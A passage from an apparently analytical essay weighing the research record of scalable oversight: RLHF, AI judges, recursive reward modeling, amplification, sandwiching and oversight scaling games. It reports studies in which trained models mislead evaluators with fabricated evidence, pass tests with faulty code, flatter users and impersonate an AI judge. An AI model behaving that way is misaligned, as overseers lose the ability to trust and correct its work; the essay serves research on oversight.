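| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become lazy.

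*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, published in ICLR Blogposts, found serious problems in the code behind these numbers. The code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model didn't see the passage at all. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound right but has no way to learn which answers are correct.

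The critics reran the second row of the table with a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full passages, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain on the other two settings, but they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. Wen's team replied that limited information was a deliberate part of the design, because real evaluators can't read everything either.

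The critics are right that this wasn't ordinary practice, and nobody should quote the 24-point rise as the normal effect of RLHF. But the reply is somewhat persuasive for the problem discussed here, because a mathematician with one afternoon to check a several-hundred-page proof is rather like a reward model that can't see the passage. However, Wen's team also hid the passage from the model being trained, whereas a capable model might know where the gap on page 140 is. The missing experiment would give the full passage to the model and withhold it only from the reward model. If the model still learned to mislead when it could have learned to be right, the original claim would be much stronger.

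Other evidence suggests that the danger is real, whatever its size. *Machine Bullshit* found that misleading language increased after RLHF. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which evaluators tended to favour answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions that link such preferences in the data to changes in the trained model, which could let developers check a dataset before using it.

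Lang and Forré propose a way to learn from a judge who is mistaken about what he saw. If developers know what he believed he saw, they can treat his rating as a judgment of that instead of what happened. Suppose he gives a report v points if he believes its verdict is correct, plus f points if he finds it fluent. If he believes every fluent report, a rating of 5 shows only that v + f = 5. If he then gives a rating of 1 to a fluent report that he knows is wrong, f = 1 and v = 4. Developers can now put more weight on correctness in training, but they still need a way to tell which reports are correct. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of AI models for this, a theoretical proposal that they do not test in an experiment.

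### Does commercial success count?

Lang and Forré list ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude among the systems whose developers have used learning from human feedback or a close variant. In 2018, the evidence for the method came mostly from games and simulated robots, and Leike and colleagues proposed extending it to work such as answering emails and software engineering. It has since worked on language, which was a harder task. One could call this progress in Lakatos's sense, because someone who thought developers had to write goals as formulas, or demonstrate every skill, wouldn't have expected a few thousand comparisons to improve a general assistant.

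The opposite answer is that sales show only that people like the product, which is what the training optimises for. Sales also don't show how much reward modeling contributed. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that developers could get similar assistants by training on good examples or by prompting. It still favours using rewards in future systems, because a chess program that only imitates people, for example, can't invent strategies that entirely outclass theirs. But people's approval is least reliable when they judge work that is better than their own.

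The first answer is right about tasks whose results people can check. Early experiments on language already established this, so another billion users would add little evidence. Commercial success provides almost no evidence about the proof with the hidden gap.

### AI feedback: core or belt?

The core idea of reward modeling is that a model can learn people's intentions from their feedback. People never gave most of the rewards. In the 2017 experiments, they judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and a neural network scored the rest. Developers now often ask a language model for the verdicts people used to give, which doesn't necessarily abandon the core idea.

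Using an AI judge preserves the core of reward modeling only if people can overrule the judge. If developers check it against careful people and correct it when they differ, they have changed only the belt, because the judge is still an inexpensive way to predict human verdicts. If nobody can overrule it, the model is learning the judge's preferences instead, and the core is lost. Kenton and colleagues' baseline model learned to impersonate its AI judge, which shows why being able to overrule the judge matters in practice.

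Rubrics, lists of criteria for scoring an answer, can move reward modeling further from predicting human preferences. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), one model splits up a task, gives the parts to copies of itself and writes rubrics for scoring their work. Training favours rubrics whose rankings agree with verified outcomes. People still choose the tasks, but the rubrics no longer have to predict what anyone prefers. By Lakatos's criterion this is a different research programme that uses reward modeling's techniques, while Laudan could call it a later stage of the same tradition. Lakatos's criterion is more useful to a funder here, because a method that needs verified outcomes can't replace one meant for tasks that lack them.

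### The part that was supposed to go beyond us

Recursive reward modeling has a much shorter record. Critique models supplied one piece of it, a trained helper, but not the recursion.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested another piece, the hypothesis that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original answer, and that the next level is easier again. It reports support from experiments in which people evaluated people, people evaluated AI, and AI evaluated AI. This is encouraging, but an easier question isn't always more useful. Our mathematician might correctly decide that one critic has misread another and still not know whether the proof is valid.

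*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* comes closer to the 2018 design because it trains the solver and the evaluator together. It found that solving, splitting up and evaluating tasks each needed a separate training signal. If so, developers can't assume that a model able to do a task will evaluate it well without further training.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on the full sequence, in which people use one trained helper to train a second, and the second to train a third, on work beyond their own ability. So the main question from 2018, whether errors accumulate, remains open. Suppose each round adds 4 percentage points of error and carries over g times the previous round's error. If g is 0.5, the total never exceeds 8%. If g is 1.2, it reaches about 30% by the fifth round. Errors stay bounded only if g is below 1, and an experiment with three or four rounds could start to measure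 g.

| What to look at | Basic reward modeling | Recursive extension |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of success | Clear when a true score exists; otherwise it tends to become approval | Clear since 2018, but untested in full |
| The comparison | Excellent in 2017; commercial use has no proper baseline | Trained critics beat untrained ones; no full sequence to compare |
| The next task | From robots and games to general assistants | From a plan for judging novels to critiques of summaries and code |
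| The response to failure | Good: fresh feedback, and a curve that passed an advance test | Too few attempts to judge |

Basic reward modeling is progressive for work that its judges can check. The recursive extension isn't degenerating, since its researchers have had few failures to explain away, but Lakatos's leniency towards budding programmes should have a limit. The extension is eight years old, so a team asking for money to work on it should be able to give a date for the first three-round experiment.

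### Testing whether evaluation is easier

Recursive reward modeling assumes that evaluation is easier than doing for many tasks. Because the claim is only about "many" tasks, almost no single result could refute it. Leike and colleagues supported it with the widely held belief that P and NP differ. But that belief is about solutions an algorithm can check, such as a round trip on a map, and an algorithm can't be persuaded by a well-written wrong answer the way a human evaluator can.

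Wen and colleagues' results, despite their faults, show that how easy an answer is to evaluate depends partly on what produced it. In the first setting in their table, evaluators chose between two answers and were wrong 42.9% of the time before the model was trained. On the same questions after training, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. A fair test therefore has to use outputs from a model that has trained against the judges.

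Long proofs with Lean certificates would suit such a test. Researchers could hide the certificates, plant flaws in some of the proofs, and ask mathematicians from other specialties to judge a model's reports with the help of trained assistants. After each round of training, they would use the certificates and the planted flaws to measure what share of the wrong reports the mathematicians had accepted. If that share stayed low for several rounds while the model became better at checking proofs than any of the mathematicians, the assumption would have passed a hard test. If the share kept rising despite fresh feedback and newly trained assistants, evaluation would not be easier in the sense the recursion requires, at least for proofs.

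## Judging the record of amplification and of scalable oversight as a field

Amplification has a thinner record than debate or reward modeling. Its supporters believe that hard thinking divides into small, trustworthy steps and that a model trained on the combined result stays trustworthy, but most experiments test only half of this. An experiment can show that dividing a task raises a model's score without testing whether the steps or the trained model can be trusted.

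### Splitting by program, by person and by page

The five toy tasks that Christiano and colleagues used in 2018 show amplification under ideal conditions. One of them works like a set of 64 numbered boxes, each containing a slip with a box number on it. The model has to say which box someone reaches by starting at box x and following the slips k times, written σᵏ(x). The hand-written program that stood in for the judge halves the journey:

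σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)).

To find the box after 40 steps, it uses a copy of the model to work out where the first 20 steps lead, then where 20 more lead from there.

The program answered about 7,000 queries for this task, and at most 24,000 for any of the five tasks. A second model learned to imitate how the program split questions and took over the rest. Ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. This comparison is the paper's best evidence for amplification, because it suggests that teaching a model how to divide a problem can take far fewer examples than teaching it the answers. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question.

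Both halves of the journey have to be right. If copies made independent errors on 1% of the simplest questions and nothing corrected them, the error rate would be about 2% after one doubling and 28% after five. The model still learned the task, losing only a little accuracy from one level to the next. But the data always directly supplied correct answers to the simplest questions, such as what the slip in box 12 says, and a mathematician judging a long proof has no such source.

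Christiano and colleagues said that these experiments provide no evidence about whether people can divide up real tasks. Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, tried to find out. Ought (2018) describes an app called Relay, in which people worked on a problem one after another, each with a strict time limit, such as ten minutes. Another app, Mosaic, let them split questions into smaller ones. Participants with full background knowledge and unlimited time answered the smaller questions that would have provided little evidence about whether splitting works.

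Ought's January 2020 experiment used short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Ought (2020) reports that judging the claims without any argument was no more accurate than chance, and that checking one or two levels of argument was more accurate across a range of settings. The method distinguished only some valid arguments from invalid ones, and Ought called its analysis exploratory.

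This is modest evidence that people can catch a bad argument without seeing all of it. However, a film review takes a few minutes to read, so nobody needed to divide the work. The result also isn't specific to amplification, because debate and related approaches also involve judging one step at a time. Evans, who shared the report on a forum for alignment researchers, described its aim as learning whether amplification, debate and related approaches were viable.

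One participant in another online discussion thought Ought had tended to choose experiments where success would support a case for safety, rather than ones where failure would count against the whole idea. That is a reasonable way to start, but such experiments can't produce the kind of failure that Lakatos wanted researchers to learn from. By September 2022 Ought was publishing a tutorial on writing programs that combine calls to language models, according to its *Factored Cognition* page. EleutherAI, a research group, had already found that splitting tasks greatly improved GPT-3's arithmetic.

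The most ambitious test was OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which cut whole novels into passages by a fixed rule. GPT-3 learned to summarise the passages, first from summaries people had written and then from people's choices between pairs of its own. It then summarised the summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. People judging these higher-level summaries read only the summaries below, which made each judgement more than 50 times cheaper than if they had read the book.

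The final summaries matched human quality for about 5% of books. Many left out important details or missed the broader context. One version, trained only on human-written examples, summarised Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. Its best attempt mentioned a woman named Laura who had breast cancer, then moved on to Middle East policy without explaining who she was.

The design also has a weakness that matters for trust, because a person comparing summaries of the whole novel can't tell if the summary of one passage left out a murder. Wu and colleagues point out that someone with access to all the levels can trace a suspicious fact back to the text. This helps with invented facts but not with omissions, which leave nothing in the summary to trace.

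Wu and colleagues credit both amplification and recursive reward modeling as inspirations, and their experiment seems to be the closest anyone has come to the multi-round test that recursive reward modeling needs. They found that more training on passages generally improved the summaries one level up, so mistakes in the passage summaries probably affect the higher levels too, though they didn't measure this systematically. The experiment falls short of the full test because people can read a novel and check the result themselves, so nobody had to rely on the assistants for work beyond human ability.

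In 2025, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind still listed amplification, recursive reward modeling and market making as "not yet evaluated on realistic tasks". This is a little unfair to the work on book summaries, since summarising a novel is a realistic task. It is accurate for the original form of amplification, in which a model is trained to imitate what a person and copies of the model produce together. There seem to be no later tests of that form. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* comes close, but it relies on verified outcomes, which amplification is meant to work without.

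### Models that call themselves

In December 2025 a similar structure appeared in research with a different purpose. Language models can read only a limited amount of text at once, and they often do worse as the text gets longer. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposed keeping the text out of the model's input. Their method stores the text as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model little more than its length and a way to access it. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, cut it into pieces and call a model on each piece. It stores the results in other variables and builds its answer from them.

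These are the scores for GPT-5, which used the smaller GPT-5-mini for its calls:

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Text stored outside, no calls | One level of calls | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions needing several of 1,000 documents | 0.0 (too long to read) | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Sorting and counting nearly every entry in a list | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
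| Comparing nearly every pair of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The middle column is an ablation that keeps the programming environment but removes the recursion. On the first two tasks, nearly all the gain comes from storing the text outside the model, and recursive calls add little. On the last two, which require close attention to almost everything in the text, the calls clearly help. This is good evidence that dividing a task can raise scores, but only on some tasks.

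Results also depend on who divides up the problem. On a set of long mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 scored 26.0 by itself, 5.6 when it wrote its own programs of calls, and 32.0 when the researchers gave it hints about how to break the problems up. This gives some support to Christiano and colleagues' decision to put a person in charge of splitting questions, at least until models get better at it.

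Extra levels of calls can lower scores. Qwen3-Coder's score on the sorting and counting task fell from 48.0 with one level to 32.0 with three. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors in its programs, which spread to further calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) found a similar decline with Kimi K2, which scored 86.6 on the same benchmark by itself, 60.0 with one level and 55.0 with two. These were single runs of 20 questions, so the drop from 60.0 to 55.0 means little, but the drop from 86.6 to 60.0 is large. Some of the failures came from formatting rather than reasoning. On an easier task, another model with two levels of calls ignored a number hidden in the text and listed the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics instead.

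The worst failure was in *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to work out taxes and airline baggage fees from written regulations. GPT-5.1 answered 86.3% of the baggage questions correctly when it read the rules directly, but only 12.5% as a recursive language model. On tax calculations, its score fell from 54.3% to 11.4%. A plausible explanation is that rules refer to one another, so a copy of the model that sees one clause can miss an exception three pages later, though *DAR* didn't test this. Taking the rules out of the prompt probably wasn't the cause, because GPT-5.1 scored 88.9% on baggage when it could search them with ordinary command-line tools. The limit of 10 rounds and 50 calls may also have lowered the scores. Qwen3-Coder did better with the recursive method on yes-or-no tax questions, where its score rose from 59.1% to 69.7%.

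### Same structure, different aim

Zhang and colleagues cite the 2021 book summaries as a method for one kind of long text, but they don't cite Christiano and colleagues' 2018 paper. Their citations alone don't settle whether they are working on the same programme. The claim they would defend after a failure is better evidence. If recursive language models gave accurate answers but misled their users whenever nobody could check, Zhang and colleagues' main claim, about handling long inputs, would still hold, but the same result would be a disaster for amplification.

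By Lakatos's criterion, these are two programmes that share a technique, as Einstein's and Lorentz's shared a set of equations. Laudan might call the newer one a branch of an older tradition, but they share few commitments. Recursive language models have no human judge, and their developers usually know the right answers to the test questions.

Amplification trains a single model to give the team's answer directly, without dividing the task, whereas a recursive language model divides the task every time someone uses it. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on a larger one's recorded work, but this taught it to divide tasks better rather than to answer without dividing them.

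This difference affects what we can conclude from one of the most interesting results. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on nested arithmetic problems such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit, which is 7 here. One model read all the working so far, and the other read only the part it was currently solving. Both did almost perfectly on problems like those in training. When the working grew to 1.5 to 2 times the training limit, the first model's accuracy fell to 14.2%, while the second's stayed at 99.6%.

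Yang and colleagues explain that a model given only its own sub-problem can't learn the shortcuts available to a model with access to everything, such as copying a number that happens to match the answer. This result bears more directly on trust than the others, because a copy that isn't given the larger question also has less chance to tailor its answer to it. But the protection lasts only while the copies stay isolated. Amplification's final model is given the whole question at once, so it could learn the shortcuts that isolation prevented.

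| Experiment | Who divided the task | Who handled the parts | What a model was trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | A hand-written program, then a model imitating it | Copies of the model | The combined answers |
| Ought | The writers of the arguments | People | No model took part |
| Wu and colleagues | A fixed rule | The same model at every level | Human summaries and preferences |
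| Zhang and colleagues | The model, by writing code | A model | Nothing, in the main tests |

No row in the table describes an experiment in which people divided a hard task and a model learned from their combined answers. None of the experiments tested whether a trained model stayed honest where its judge couldn't check it. The successes therefore support amplification's claim about dividing tasks, except for rules and other material whose parts depend heavily on each other. They provide almost no evidence about its claim about trust.

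Researchers have mostly stopped running the experiment rather than explaining away failures, so it would be misleading to call this record degenerating. The 2018 paper predicted that learning to divide tasks would continue to require far fewer resources than learning to do them, even for realistic work, and anyone could now test this. Mathematicians could divide up the checking of long proofs whose flaws the researchers already know, and a model could learn from their combined verdicts. Researchers could then compare the trained model with the team it imitated. If the model accepted flawed proofs that the team had rejected, training would have lost some of the trustworthiness that amplification is supposed to preserve.

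### A field without a core

The term "scalable oversight" covers amplification, debate, reward modeling and much else. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* also applies it to weak-to-strong generalization, methods that give models written principles, methods that grade each step of their reasoning, and AI control, which aims to keep a system safe even if it is trying to subvert its overseers.

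These methods share no assumption that a single result could refute. If lying turned out to be easier than refuting a lie, that would count against debate, but written principles might still work. If models could always hide their reasoning, that would weaken grading the steps more than it would weaken a control method that restricts what the model can do. Scalable oversight is therefore better described as a problem than as a research programme. Its researchers do increasingly share a set of tests, which could still make them one community by Kuhn's criterion.

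### Putting the model in the middle

The best-known test is **sandwiching**, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. It requires a model that knows more about a task than one group of people but less than another. The less knowledgeable group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model without help from the experts, who then judge how well the group did. For the long proof, the mathematician from another specialty would supervise the model, and specialists would check afterwards whether his verdicts were right.

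The design is useful because it creates a supervision problem that researchers can score today. In an early version, run by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people answered exam questions and questions about stories with help from an unreliable assistant. Answer keys replaced the experts, and participants chatted with the model instead of training it.

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues has the same three layers. Ordinary raters correctly judged 75.1% of sentences and the AI 87.7%, measured against labels from specially trained fact-checkers. The researchers tested ten conditions on the sentences where the AI was least confident. Raters scored 67.3% without help and 73.3% when they saw only the AI's search results and the quotations it selected. With arguments for both sides, a simple form of debate, they scored 64.9%, but the drop from the unaided score could be due to chance.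 Explanations that included the AI's verdict made raters more likely to accept its mistakes.

Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when raters judged the uncertain sentences with this plain evidence and the AI judged the rest. This result is useful whichever proposal someone favours. But the gain may not last, because the evidence stopped helping raters as they gained practice, and the more leading kinds of assistance became harmful.

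### Weak teachers and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model as the weak supervisor. They measured the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, the strong model has recovered half the gap. If it scored only 60% with the weak labels, it would have recovered none of the gap.

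When GPT-4 learned from a model of about GPT-2's ability, it typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks. Adding a loss term that favored its own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. But the strong models usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, which is discouraging because that is exactly what a reward model does.

The test is inexpensive to run and gives a number that other groups can try to beat, which is especially important for a problem without a shared theory. But a small model's mistakes may be unlike a person's. GPT-4 was also trained on a vast amount of human writing, so it might imitate human errors much more easily than GPT-2's. A good score with a small model as teacher could therefore overstate how well the method would work with human teachers.

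### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Both tests measure success at particular levels of ability. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to predict how success changes as the overseen model becomes more capable relative to its overseer. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to prevent it: the party game Mafia, debate, a search for backdoors hidden in code, and a war game. They rated the players with Elo, the chess rating system, and related these ratings to the models' general ability.

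In ordinary Elo, a player 400 points behind has about one chance in 11 of winning. The paper also considers nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee the next. Each step is easier when the gap between the models is smaller, but every step has to succeed. Amplification and recursive reward modeling rely on similar bootstrapping.

Dividing the gap into smaller steps makes each step more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the total gap is 400 points and the game gives the overseer a 300-point advantage. One big step succeeds 36% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 64% of the time, so both succeed 41% of the time. With four steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, but the chance that all four succeed drops to 33%. Without the 300-point advantage, dividing the gap lowers the chance of success,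 from 9% with one step to 6% with two.

For a 400-point gap in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates for nested oversight:

- debate: 51.7%
- Mafia: 13.5%
- backdoors in code: 10.0%
- war game: 9.4%

The estimates fall further for stronger systems. Debate does much better than the other games, but it still fails almost half the time, and the games are too different for the ranking to show that debate is the best oversight method. The experiment also didn't train models to debate honestly, which is the main purpose of the 2018 proposal. The curve is more useful than the ranking because it predicts how quickly a method should get worse, which researchers can check with the next generation of models.

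### Progress on a problem

Lakatos's standard can't apply to a field that has no core. Laudan's approach fits better, since he judged traditions largely by how well they solved problems. In cancer research, for example, surgeons, chemists and immunologists may agree on very little, but they can all ask whether more patients with the same disease survive.

Supervised systems can become more accurate just because the models improved, much as cancer survival rates can rise just because doctors find tumours earlier. A fair measure would hold the gap in ability between judge and model constant, then track how many wrong answers the judge accepts with each method and with none. If that number fell from year to year, the field would be making progress, no matter whose method was responsible. Nobody seems to have kept such a record across several generations of models.

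By this standard, the field has improved its tests more than its results. In 2022, a result looked like a success if people with an assistant beat both the assistant and people working alone. Researchers now also ask whether deferring to the assistant would have done as well, and how people behave when it is wrong. Engels and colleagues added a way to state how large a gap a result covers. These advances would remain useful even if every current proposal failed. Reliable gains from supervision itself have been small. For example, Jain and colleagues' best combination scored 3.6 points higher than the AI working alone.

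The tests also have a weakness, because each needs a reliable source of correct answers. Jain and colleagues expect such answers to become harder to get as models catch up with the experts who supply them. In mathematics, computer-checked proofs can replace the experts, so researchers could keep testing judges on models that outperform every mathematician. No such proof exists for questions like whether a safety plan has overlooked something, and there the experts who form the top layer of the sandwich may be the first part of the test to fail.
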